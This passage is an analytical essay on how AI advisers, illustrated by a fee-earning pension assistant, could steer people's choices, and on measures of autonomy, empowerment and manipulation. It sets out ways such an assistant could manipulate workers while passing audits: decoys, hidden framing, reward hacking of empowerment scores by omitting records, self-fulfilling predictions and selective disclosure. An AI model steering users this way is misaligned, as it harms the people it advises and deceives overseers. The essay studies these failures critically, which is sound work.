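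An employer could also set no default and require every worker to pick a plan, which Sunstein and Thaler call coerced choosing. In research they cite, more employees joined a savings plan under this rule than when they had to sign up, but fewer than under automatic enrolment. They object that many employees don't want to choose, and that forcing them to is paternalistic too. Sunstein adds that people may lack the time or expertise to choose and may welcome a default. He and Thaler still recommend active choice in some cases, such as asking people who get a driving licence whether they want to donate their organs.

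Sweden tried something close to active choice when it moved part of its state pension into individual accounts. A large publicity campaign urged people to pick their own investments from more than 450 funds. The most popular fund, with about 5 per cent of the market, invested mainly in internet stocks. In 2003, Sunstein and Thaler thought it was too soon to say how well people had chosen, but they doubted that so many options helped.

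Active choice also removes only the default's influence. The assistant can still steer workers with decoys, selective tests, and the order and wording of the plans. It might even gain influence, because a worker who has to decide today may rely on its advice more than one who can wait.

The most thorough alternative is an architect with no target, such as a firm that gets the same flat fee whatever workers choose and shows them a plain page. Sunstein and Thaler consider a cafeteria director who tries to give people what they would choose on their own, and object that people often have no such preference for her to follow. This is a good objection to trying to match people's preferences, but it has less force against declining to steer, which doesn't require knowing what anybody prefers.

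But declining to steer can cost people money. In the earlier example of the 600,000-dollar plan, the worker's expected savings were 77,500 dollars lower if the architect didn't steer her. An architect who knows this can't avoid responsibility by shuffling the list, and an AI that has tried different pages on thousands of workers will usually know it.

This is a better argument than the claim that steering is unavoidable, but it depends on the architect having good aims. Suppose the assistant works for fees, and the target would leave the worker with only 400,000 dollars, while every other plan would leave her with 500,000. Her expected savings are then 487,500 dollars with the alphabetical list and 410,000 with steering, so steering now costs her 77,500 dollars. If these two cases are the only possibilities, and she cares only about her expected savings, she should want a steering assistant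 only if it is more likely than not to be on her side. Knowing that all eight plans stay open doesn't help her judge whether it is.

### Influence that is easy to resist

Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, but Saghai points out that they admit they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". He thinks leaving the options open isn't enough, because many nudges change how people see the options without their noticing. On his stricter view, an influence preserves freedom of choice only if people keep every option they had before and can easily resist it.

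An influence is easy to resist if a person who didn't want to do what the influencer wants could avoid doing it with little effort. She must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from acting on it. The influencer must not undermine either ability, for example by deceiving her, rushing her, or approaching her when she is tired or distracted. Saghai calls an influence a "behavioural prod" if it works like a nudge and leaves every option open but is hard to resist.

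Putting healthy food at eye level is a nudge by this standard, but a television advertisement in which a narrator reads a drug's side effects in a monotone over pictures of butterflies and happy people is not. An experiment in which a researcher led people to believe, falsely, that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it is also not a nudge. The participants later said they liked asparagus more and would pay more for it.

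This condition would rule out much of what the pension assistant might do. The assistant couldn't lie about fees, display a countdown clock or wait until the end of a long shift to make its offer. A ticked box beside a clear link to the other plans would probably be allowed, at least for workers who already have some idea of what they want. Nine workers in ten taking the target plan doesn't show that the assistant has violated the condition, because those workers may have been content to go along with it and never tried to resist.

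The condition is harder to apply to an architect that models each person. When a policy affects a group, Saghai judges it by how easily the average member can resist it. Suppose the assistant has five methods of steering, and each works on a different fifth of the workforce. Each method fails on most workers, so the average worker resists it easily and all five meet the condition. But an assistant that knows which method works on each worker can steer everyone.

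Saghai could answer that health officials are responsible for the effects they can reasonably predict, including effects on people more vulnerable than average, and that the same should hold for a firm whose software makes such predictions. In *Shifting the concept of nudge*, the philosopher Brynn Welch argues for a different test: whether the influence is easy to resist from the point of view of the person it affects. This test deals with the five methods, but applying it requires knowing what each worker can resist. The assistant may be the only party with that information, so a regulator would need access to its model of the worker.

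A good model of the worker could also help the assistant avoid being noticed. Saghai relies on psychological evidence that people become alert when their behaviour conflicts with their goals, at least if the goals are strong and settled. They are less likely to examine a decision that feels right. The assistant could therefore move her in steps too small to produce any sense of conflict. It is unclear whether this breaks Saghai's rule, because the assistant hasn't damaged her ability to notice pressure, but has only avoided triggering that ability.

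The condition offers the least protection to people who have no preference to begin with. Saghai grants that someone who is indifferent has no wish to resist, so his test doesn't apply to influences that create a preference from nothing. He at first concluded that these influences are not nudges, but in his reply to critics, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (Saghai 2013), he says that they may or may not be easy to resist. This is a problem for pensions, because Sunstein and Thaler's case for steering begins with the claim that many workers have no firm views about how much to save or how much risk to take. The case for steering is therefore strongest for the workers with the least firm views, whom Saghai's condition protects least.

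Saghai thinks some control over people's choices is acceptable. He wants strong protection for choices that shape a whole life, such as those about having children or how to die, and little or none for trivial ones. He also agrees with a critic that removing unimportant options, such as some brands of toothpaste, can make people freer by leaving them less to think about. But an AI that advises someone every day could steer thousands of choices, each too small to deserve protection. Together, those choices could determine what she spends, whom she meets and what work she looks for.

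### AI choice engines

Sunstein (2024) applies his approach to AI in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, which proposes "choice engines", AI systems that would help people choose when they lack information or are prone to error. The goal is to reduce "internalities", the harms that people impose on their future selves, as when someone smokes and later wishes he had quit.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines could serve the goals of a liberal society. Laws might authorise or even require them. They would leave people free to choose while adapting their help to each person. Automatic enrolment often starts everyone at a savings rate of 3 per cent, and Sunstein and Thaler had already worried that this leads some people to save less than they would have chosen for themselves. A choice engine could fix this by starting each worker at a rate that fits her income and debts.

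Sunstein also says that legal safeguards are necessary because self-interested or badly informed people might control these systems and exploit users' biases, and because the systems might deceive or manipulate users. In 2003, he and Thaler offered the right to opt out as a strong safeguard against bad planners, but he no longer relies on it alone. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, also goes beyond steering that people may ignore, suggesting that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of the costs they impose on others.

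Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* criticises even well-meant nudging by AI. It accepts that AI may weaken one of John Stuart Mill's arguments for liberty, that people know their own circumstances best. But Mill also thought that people develop their judgement by making choices. Someone who follows good recommendations for ten years can still opt out, but she may no longer be able to tell when she should. As her own judgement weakens, it also becomes more sensible for her to keep following the AI's recommendations.

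The essay's evidence for this is indirect. It cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice work but 17 per cent worse on an exam taken without it. This suggests that help can hinder learning, but those students were meant to learn a skill, and a worker who picks a pension once or twice in her life may have little skill to lose. Sunstein can also reply that attention is limited, and that help with pensions leaves people more of it for decisions they care about. That reply gets weaker as choice engines take on more decisions, and the essay's hypothetical engine also advises on medical treatment and careers.

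*Brave New Nudge* also raises the question of who decides what counts as a bias. A choice engine is meant to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of biases. Suppose a worker would rather spend 200 dollars a month on her children now than put it into her pension. The engine has to either treat this as a failure of self-control and steer her towards saving, or treat it as what she really wants and leave her alone. A firm that earns fees on pension savings would profit from steering her towards saving. Either way, every plan stays open and she can opt out with a click, so a regulator who checked only for those things would approve the engine in both cases.

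## The view that autonomy can be measured by what a person is able to do

Libertarian paternalism needs a measure of each worker's welfare, and whoever defines that measure largely decides where the workers end up. Researchers in another tradition try to avoid judging what is good for people. They measure how much a person is able to do, whatever she does with that ability, and would have a machine protect or increase it. Economists have tried to define this quantity for lists of options, and computer scientists have built assistants that maximise versions of it.

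### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another. They proposed three axioms, or conditions that a plausible ranking should meet. Applied to the pension website, the axioms are:

- Two lists with only one plan each give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
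- A list of two plans gives more freedom than a list with only one of them.
- Adding the same new plan to two lists doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Only one ranking satisfies all three conditions, though they look modest. Under that ranking, a longer list always gives more freedom than a shorter one, and lists of equal length give the same amount.

The proof starts with the first axiom, under which a list with only plan A gives as much freedom as a list with only plan B. The third axiom keeps the two lists equal when the same other plans are added to both, so replacing one plan in a list with another never changes how much freedom the list gives. Any list of eight plans can be turned into any other list of eight by such replacements, so all lists of eight give equal freedom. Under the second axiom, A and B together give more freedom than B alone. Adding the same plans to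 both lists preserves that difference, so a ninth plan always adds freedom to a list of eight.

If this measure were the pension assistant's autonomy objective, the assistant would aim to make the list of plans as long as possible. It would have no reason to delete a plan, but it would have a reason to add a decoy, which would count as giving the worker more freedom while making her more likely to choose the target. Splitting the target into three versions would also raise the count.

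Pattanaik and Xu didn't think anyone should measure freedom this way, and they called the counting principle "naive". Van Hees (2004) writes in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, showing that at least one of the axioms had to be weakened or dropped.

### Bad options and near-duplicates

They suspected the third axiom. If one person can travel only by train and another only in a blue car, neither has a choice, so they are equally free. If each of them then also gets a red car, the axiom implies that they are still equally free, although the first can now choose between a train and a car and the second can choose only the colour of the car.

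The economist Amartya Sen had a more basic objection, that the whole framework ignores what people prefer. On a simple count, eight plans with ruinous fees give a worker as much freedom as eight good ones. Van Hees replies that preferences affect how valuable someone's freedom is but not how much of it she has. That may be right as an analysis of the word "freedom", but a designer who wants the assistant to offer decent plans must still include the quality of the plans in its objective.

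Economists can measure freedom of choice without asking what a particular person wants. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of this research, describes rankings based on a set of possible preferences. In one version, a new plan adds freedom only if someone with one of those preferences would prefer it to every plan already on the list. A decoy that offers the same terms as another plan for a higher fee adds nothing, since nobody would prefer it. But someone has to choose which preferences to include. If the firm leaves out those of people who want a guaranteed income, the assistant can remove every guaranteed-income plan without any measured loss of freedom.

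Other economists have tried to measure how different the options are. One proposed measure uses only the two options that are furthest apart. Van Hees objects that, by this measure, citizens who may voice only the two most extreme political opinions have as much freedom of speech as citizens who may also voice many opinions in between. The pension assistant could likewise drop the six plans between the safest and the riskiest without lowering the score.

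He then tries a more careful rule. If two lists give equal freedom, a new option should add more freedom to the list it differs from more. He measures that difference from the most similar option already on the list. If one list already gives more freedom, it should still do so after the new option is added to both, as long as the option differs from it at least as much as from the other list. The rule leads to a contradiction with as few as four evenly spaced options, such as holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, even though it sounds reasonable.

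One list contains only a one-week holiday and another only a four-week holiday. They rank equally because neither offers a choice. If a three-week holiday is added to both, the first list ranks higher, because the new holiday is two weeks longer than the one-week holiday but only one week shorter than the four-week holiday. Adding a two-week holiday to both doesn't change the ranking, because it is one week from its nearest neighbour on either list. The first list now has holidays of one, two and three weeks, and the second has two, three and four. But if the two-week holiday is added first and the three-week holiday second, the same reasoning ranks the second list higher. Van Hees finds a similar contradiction when he measures from the furthest option instead of the nearest. He doesn't conclude that diversity is impossible to measure, and he mentions other approaches that avoid the problem.

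It may also be hard to list a person's options at all, because outcomes often depend on what several people do, a point *Ranking Sets of Objects* credits to the economist Kaushik Basu. A worker can join the pooled retirement plan from the earlier example, but she can't choose low fees, because the fees depend on how many of her colleagues join. So it is unclear whether the low-fee version is one of her options.

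### Empowerment as channel capacity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that handles such uncertainty, because it starts from a person's actions and their likely effects. They called it empowerment. It borrows from the theory of communication by treating the world as a channel, like a telephone line. The person puts an action in at one end and an outcome comes out at the other. Her empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the greatest amount of information that the outcome could carry about her action:

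- empowerment = the maximum, over all the ways she might mix her actions, of H(outcome) − H(outcome given action)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before anyone knows what she did, and the second is how uncertain it remains once her action is known. If her actions make no difference to the outcome, the two terms are equal and her empowerment is zero.

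On the pension website, each click leads to one plan for certain, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest, at log₂ 8 or 3 bits, when she is equally likely to click on each of the eight plans. A second link to the same plan adds nothing, because it leads to the same outcome. Nearly identical plans still count in full if they are different outcomes in the model of the world.

Now suppose that the assistant steers so well that 95 per cent of workers choose the target and the rest divide evenly among the other seven plans. The entropy of their actual choices is

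- 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(7/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.36 = 0.43 bits

Each worker's empowerment is still 3 bits. Empowerment is a maximum over every mix of actions a worker might take, including an even one, so the mix she actually takes doesn't affect it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) note in *AvE* that the mix used in the calculation "never generates the behavior directly". Steering changes which actions people take but not the channel from actions to outcomes, so no amount of steering by an assistant lowers anyone's empowerment.

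Supporters of the measure can reply that it should work this way. A vegetarian who never orders steak is still able to order it, and a measure that fell whenever people acted predictably would treat firm convictions as a lack of freedom. This is a good reason to measure ability separately from behaviour, but a measure of ability alone can't show whether a worker takes the target out of conviction or because of how the assistant arranged the page.

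A designer might try to fix this by rewarding the entropy of people's actual choices, which falls when the assistant steers everyone to one plan. But entropy is highest when choices are spread evenly, whether or not they express what people want. The easiest way to reach the full 3 bits may be to make the page so confusing that people click at random. If one plan really were the best for nearly everybody, and the workers all figured this out for themselves, their choices would score close to zero.

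### Assistants that keep people's options open

Du and colleagues based an assistant on empowerment because guessing what people want can go badly wrong. In one experiment, blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person was trying to reach. An assistant that guessed the goal from the person's movements always succeeded when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was right. It succeeded in 55 per cent of trials when the right goal was missing, and in 50 per cent when it considered every square on the grid. Sometimes it put a block on the goal, and the person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clue.

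The assistant that maximised empowerment never guessed and succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when an assistant guessed correctly from two candidates.

Twenty volunteers then played a video game in which they landed a spacecraft with the help of a copilot program that didn't know where the landing site was. Adding a rough stand-in for empowerment to the copilot's objective raised the share of successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. Players' comments suggested that this copilot kept the craft steadier but left them less control over its sideways thrusters. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and just hover.

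Hovering makes sense under this objective because a craft in the air, unlike one on the ground, can still go almost anywhere. To keep the worker's options open, a pension assistant with the same objective might discourage her from ever buying the guaranteed income for life that she wanted, since she couldn't undo the purchase.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) makes a similar point about having a child. Parents have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that makes it harder for people to have children. Many of the most important uses of autonomy, such as marrying or learning a trade, mean giving up some options for the sake of others. A measure could allow for this by counting the new things a commitment makes possible, but then someone has to decide how finely to divide them.

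*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses "effective empowerment", which measures how much information outcomes carry about people's actions when they behave as they actually do. The change is mostly practical, because an assistant can observe how people behave but not everything they might have done. The method was tested only with simulated people, and it worked well in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In one kitchen, a simulated cook scored 91 points with this assistant, 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's goals, and 69 with one that acted at random.

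Effective empowerment does reflect steering. When the outcome of every click is certain, it equals the entropy of people's actual choices, so it would be about 0.43 bits for the steered workers. But for the same reason it would rise to 3 bits if they clicked at random. A theorem in the paper guarantees a minimum for a person's average success at getting what she wants, and that minimum rises with her effective empowerment. The theorem assumes that the goals people might have are spread evenly over all possible outcomes, and that people are more likely to do what serves their goals. It takes those goals as given, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes them.

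The paper also warns that an assistant able to restrict what it observes might engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, suppose the assistant on the pension website ticks one of the eight boxes at random for each worker, and 95 per cent of workers keep whatever is ticked. If the assistant takes the ticked box into account, each worker's choice is nearly certain in advance, and effective empowerment is again 0.43 bits. If its records leave out which box was ticked, the same clicks look evenly spread over the eight plans, and it scores 3 bits even though nothing has changed for the workers.

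Someone also has to specify whose empowerment any of these assistants should increase. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to empower one user of a simulated grid while a bystander pursued her own goals. In 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less effective empowerment than she would have had under a reference assistant. The researchers suggest that a manager's scheduling assistant could disempower colleagues in the same way by repeatedly booking scarce meeting rooms. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and how often the bystander lost empowerment depended heavily on the assistant's objective.

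### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham include everyone affected in their measure and give the most weight to those with the least power. At one setting, taking one person from 1 bit of power to zero outweighs any gain to three others who started with 1 bit each. They also hope that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, will follow from the measure. Some other researchers instead treat corrigibility as empowering the person in charge.

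Their main complaint about channel capacity is that it has no clear connection to people's goals. They start instead with a person's capability to attain each goal *g* that she might have:

- C(*g*) = 1 if she has already reached *g*
- C(*g*) = γ × the average value of C(*g*) one step later, if she has not

C(*g*) is zero if the process ends before she gets there. The number γ is slightly less than 1 and makes delayed success count for a little less. C(*g*) is therefore roughly the chance that she would reach *g* if she set out to. The average allows for her own mistakes and for what the AI and other people would do. The next formula combines the capabilities into her individual power:

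- power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals *g*, of C(*g*)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reaching one goal reliably counts for more than a small chance at each of several. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it treats control and chance symmetrically. A worker who can get any of eight plans for certain again has 3 bits of power. If she instead gets one of the eight at random whatever she does, each C(*g*) is 1/8. The sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, and her power is −3 bits.

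This solves the problem with entropy, because an assistant that confused workers into clicking at random would lose 6 bits. The measure also falls when an assistant steers by obstruction. Suppose the link to the full list is so hard to find that a worker who wants any plan except the target gives up half the time and takes the target. Her power is then log₂(1 + 7 × 0.5²), or about 1.5 bits, half of what it was.

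But, as in the earlier example of the flexible plan, the measure ignores how she came to want what she wants. If a framing or a suitability test persuades her to choose the target, her score is still 3 bits. The measure therefore gives the assistant a reason to keep the links working and write clearly, but no reason to let her make up her own mind.

Asking for confirmation illustrates the same limit. Heitzig and Potham show that their agent will sometimes check a command before acting on it. In their example, a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each step of delay lowers her capability by 1 per cent. If the agent obeys at once, her capability is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again when her answers disagree, her capability rises to 0.96. A second request for confirmation would lower that figure slightly. On the pension website, a confirmation screen would catch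 many workers who clicked on the wrong plan, but it wouldn't catch a worker whom the assistant had talked into the target, because she would confirm her choice.

### How many options to show, and which

An assistant that maximised channel capacity would show people as many options as possible, whereas Heitzig and Potham's agent may cut a list short, as it did with the eight plans in the earlier example. To find the best length, they model a person who picks the option she wants from a list of *k* with probability

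- e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1)

where β describes how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she hardly ever makes a mistake. Her power is then the logarithm of *k* times this probability raised to the power ζ. A longer list raises the first factor and lowers the second. The two effects balance when e^β + *k* − 1 = ζ*k*, which gives the best length:

- *k* = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

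With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options.

The worker would then get the plan she wants only 53 per cent of the time. From a list of eight she would get it 74 per cent of the time, if it was on the list. The list of nineteen still scores higher on the measure, because the score depends on being able to reach many different goals, including those she doesn't have. A worker who knows what she wants might reasonably prefer the shorter list.

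The length also depends heavily on β, which is an estimate. Raising β from 2 to 4 lengthens the list from about six to about fifty-four. If the people who run the assistant think that workers choose badly, or find it convenient to say so, they can use the formula to justify a very short list.

Heitzig and Potham work out how many options the agent would show but not which ones. In the earlier example, all seventy shortlists of four plans scored the same because of an axiom called neutrality, which makes a person's power depend only on how many goals she can attain to each degree, whichever goals those are. Heitzig and Potham don't themselves draw this conclusion about shortlists. It assumes that each plan is a separate goal, that a worker's chance of finding a plan depends only on the length of the list, and that every plan leaves her with equal power later in life. If an employer offers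 40 plans and its assistant shows the best number, 19, more than 131 billion shortlists have the same score. The assistant could show her one that contains every plan she would have considered or one that contains none of them.

This doesn't necessarily lead to steering. The agent maximises only softly, meaning it takes higher-scoring actions more often instead of always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham chose this partly because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power. Actions with equal scores are equally likely, so an agent with no other objective would pick a shortlist at random. But if the firm adds even a small reward for fees, that reward decides between the shortlists without reducing the worker's measured power, so an auditor who checked only her power would find nothing wrong.

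If the measure were not neutral between goals, somebody would have to decide which goals matter more, which is the problem it was meant to avoid. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the agent gradually learns what people want and gives likely goals more weight. It would then tend to keep the plans that workers are looking for, but it might also have a reason to change what they look for. Suppose a worker with a β of about 1.6 finds the plan she wants 41 per cent of the time in a list of eight. If she is equally likely to want any of the eight, the weighted sum inside the logarithm is 0.41², or about 0.17. If the assistant first makes it 90 per cent likely that she wants the target, and then shows her only the target, the sum is 0.9. An agent that could foresee its own influence on her wishes would score far higher by making them easy to satisfy.

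Near-duplicates distort this measure too. If the model counts three versions of the target as separate goals, a worker who never makes mistakes has 2 bits of power when the list contains those three and one rival, but only 1 bit when it contains just the target and the rival. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals could be distorted or manipulated when some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal instead. This removes the need to write a list, but someone still has to decide how finely the model divides the world into states. They warn that this decision, too, could produce a convenient but inaccurate model.

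### Dependence and false beliefs

The measure counts a goal as within someone's reach even if she needs the AI's help to reach it. A worker who can't compare pensions herself, but whose assistant would find her any plan she asked for, has the full 3 bits until the assistant stops working. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will break down, or even start minimising human power. Help would then score better if it left people able to manage alone than if it left them dependent.

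They also acknowledge that their agent might deceive people about one another, as the assistant did earlier to start the pooled plan. They present this as a hypothesis and haven't analysed it formally.

The suggested penalty on false beliefs would grow with the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the agent's own model predicts. It would discourage lies and give the agent a reason to share its model with people. But the agent would weigh the penalty against its gains, so it would still lie if the pooled plan added 1 bit to its score and the penalty subtracted half a bit.

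The agent may not even need to lie. If it tells all the workers that the others will join, and they believe it, they all join. If it tells them the others will stay out, they all stay out. Either prediction comes true, so the workers' beliefs are accurate and there is no penalty, even though the agent has decided which outcome happens. The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so it would not prevent a worker from taking the target because of a one-sided description of its risks.

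## The view that influence must pass through the person's own reasoning

A worker might come to want the target plan by comparing fees, or because the box beside it was already ticked. She is equally able to get any of the eight plans either way, but some philosophers think her autonomy depends on how she came to want the target. In their view, the assistant may change her mind only by giving her reasons that she can weigh for herself.

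### Control over one's own evaluation

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made an influential case against nudging in 2010. They distinguish freedom, which concerns the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, which concerns how far she controls her own evaluation and deliberation. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes a passage that applies this distinction to pensions. An employer who sets up a new voluntary savings plan gives the staff another option, and they save more mainly because the plan exists. An employer who sets a default adds no options and pushes the staff towards one they already had. This leaves their freedom virtually unaffected, but unless the push takes the form of rational persuasion, it reduces their autonomy, because what they do partly reflects the employer's tactics.

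Gingerich (2015) quotes a stronger claim from the same article. Hausman and Welch write that, to the extent that nudges are attempts to undermine someone's control over her own deliberation, they are at first sight "as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion". This claim is about degree. It sounds exaggerated for a ticked box that she can untick in a second, but an assistant that gets nine in ten workers into its target has far more control over their deliberation than the box does.

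Paternalistic nudges also leave people's judgement unchanged. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that these nudges correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the mechanisms that cause them. Inertia stops a worker from joining a savings plan, so her employer enrols her automatically and inertia keeps her in. She saves more, but the same inertia would keep her in a plan with very high fees.

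### Nudges as evidence

Many nudges give people reasons. Sunstein (2024) counts reminders, warnings and the disclosure of relevant information as nudges, and telling a worker that a plan charges 2 per cent a year gives her information relevant to her decision. Hausman and Welch object to nudges like defaults, which seem to give her no information.

The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2019 that many nudges give reasons too. In his view, a worker who takes a ticked box as advice is responding to evidence, even if she couldn't explain why she follows it. If the ticked plan is the best one for six workers in ten, a worker who would find her best plan only three times in ten by reading the descriptions does well to leave the box ticked.

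If the assistant instead ticks a plan because of its fees, the page looks the same but the tick is worthless as evidence. Levy's argument therefore defends honest ticks and implies that dishonest ones resemble false statements. It applies less well to workers who keep a plan because they never looked at the page, since they aren't responding to evidence. Rewarding an optimizer for fees also creates an incentive to copy every signal people have learned to trust, including the top of the list and the label "recommended".

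### Hidden influence and induced mistakes

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how she decides. Many writers on AI have adopted this definition. Coercion differs because it leaves her capacity to decide intact but makes only one option acceptable. A person who doesn't know that someone is influencing her can't consent or resist.

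The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the mistake that the manipulator tries to cause. Beliefs, desires and emotions can fit a situation well or badly, and a manipulator tries to make them fit worse. Suppose the assistant tells the worker that her children will resent her if she picks a cheap plan. She can see that the remark is meant to make her feel guilty, but it may still make her feel guilt that her situation doesn't justify. This is more clearly manipulation on Noggle's account than on a definition based on hiddenness. His account also allows some appeals to emotion. A vivid and accurate description of poverty in old age may frighten her, but some fear of poverty is reasonable.

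### The objective it would give a machine

For the pension assistant, the view suggests an objective such as

- maximise the worker's savings, or whatever else the assistant is for
- provided that it influences her choice only by giving her reasons.

A designer could test part of the second line by describing the same facts in different ways. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between a certain $500,000 and a gamble between $400,000 and $600,000, 70 per cent of workers choose the certain sum when the assistant measures from $400,000, and 40 per cent when it measures from $600,000. Both groups have the same facts, so the facts can't explain the 30-point gap. The designer could penalise such gaps, or have a computer pick the wording at random.

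An assistant under this rule could no longer use framing or guilt trips. It would still choose which facts to mention, and an optimizer that can no longer gain anything from wording will optimize that selection instead.

### Four marks of manipulation by AI

Definitions of manipulation written for people are hard to apply to machines, which may manipulate without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the existing definitions and found four elements in them: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

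A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. One way to check for this incentive is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through a person's beliefs or wishes. On the pension website, the page affects what the worker believes, her belief affects what she clicks, and her click earns the fee. If the firm trained the assistant on a reward that didn't depend on her choice, the path would disappear. But an incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a poorly trained system may never act on it. Nor is it necessary, because a language model can pick up manipulative habits from the novels and internet text it learned from.

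Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as planning how the behaviour affects some objective, a definition that makes no claims about machine minds. A related test, which they take from work on what makes something an agent, is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. For example, if workers began to favour the bottom of the list and the assistant moved its target plan there, the order of the plans was not accidental.

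Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. This definition of coercion seems too broad, because a worker who sees through a sales pitch and dislikes it can ignore it. It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. She might know that she is talking to an AI but not that it earns fees, or know about the fees but not why it chose a particular sentence.

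Judging whether an influence is harmful requires comparing its effects with what would have happened otherwise and deciding which changes in a person are bad. Some researchers avoid that decision by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn software that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more. They do not settle on a definition of their own, and they recommend precautions such as audits.

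Later experiments show that such marks are hard to turn into a working safeguard. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In most conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, which was harmful in some (such as promoting high-risk investment) and benign in others. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to the transcripts. Of the nine scores these methods produced, only a general rating of persuasiveness tracked how far people's beliefs had moved, with a correlation of just 0.14. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. The detectors may still be good at spotting tactics, but an assistant penalised only for recognisable tactics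 could still change people's beliefs.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people talked to a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them began to see labels on manipulative replies that named the kind of pressure used, whether emotional, cognitive or social. They could open a labelled reply to see the specific tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them. This supports the idea that much of the chatbot's influence depended on being hidden. But the interface also warned of harm and described what a healthier assistant would have done, so the experiment can't separate the effect of openness from that of a warning.

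The labels were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier hardly agreed with two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. A regulator who couldn't see the pension assistant's plans would also have to identify its tactics from the text alone.

### True, open and selective

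Someone who wants you to miss a flight can tell you about real, recent plane crashes. Carroll and colleagues use this example to show that manipulation doesn't require lies. The tactic works best on a listener who gives crashes too much weight or doesn't suspect the motive. The suitability test described earlier works without either weakness. The target suits 30 workers in 100, and the test labels it a "good match" for those 30 and for 30 of the other 70. All 60 take it, even though they know exactly how the test works.

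This is not clearly wrong on any of the accounts so far. The worker evaluates the evidence herself, which is what Hausman and Welch want. Nothing is hidden and no weakness is exploited. She makes no mistake in Noggle's sense, because she is right, given her result, to believe the chance is even. Of the four marks, incentive and intent are present, covertness is absent, and whether there is harm depends on what the test is compared with. With this test 70 workers in 100 choose correctly, the same number as with no test, but a fully informative test would have given all 100 the right answer. Yet without a test nobody would have taken the target.

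Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that people can reason well while somebody nudges them, but that this creates a worry, because a designer can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. The suitability test steers workers reliably only because they reason well. A worker who ignored the odds and chose on a whim would be harder to predict.

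The assistant chose the gaps in the worker's evidence in order to get this decision from her. A defender of the view could accept the result and say that the choice is her own, because nobody ever has all the evidence and she made the best of what she had. That would be convincing if the gaps were accidental.

### What an adviser owes

The other reply is to add duties about which information an adviser must give. The simplest is a duty to reveal everything it knows about whether the target suits a worker. Under that duty, only the 30 suited workers would take the target. But an assistant can easily comply and still steer a worker's choice. Suppose there are forty relevant facts about the target, twenty for it and twenty against, and she will read only the first six. An assistant that lists all forty still decides which six she reads.

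A duty of balance would require the assistant to start with three facts on each side. With twenty facts to choose from on each side, there are about 1.3 million balanced sets of six. The assistant can still put the three strongest points in favour beside the three weakest against. Balance itself can also mislead, since a plan with ruinous fees deserves more criticism than praise.

A better duty would require the adviser to give the worker whatever information most helps her decide correctly in the time she has. Suppose a different test, just as short, asks about her plans to change jobs. It passes all 30 suited workers and only 7 of the other 70, so 93 workers in 100 make the right choice and 37 take the target. An adviser with this duty would have to use this test, and the worker wouldn't have to read any more than before.

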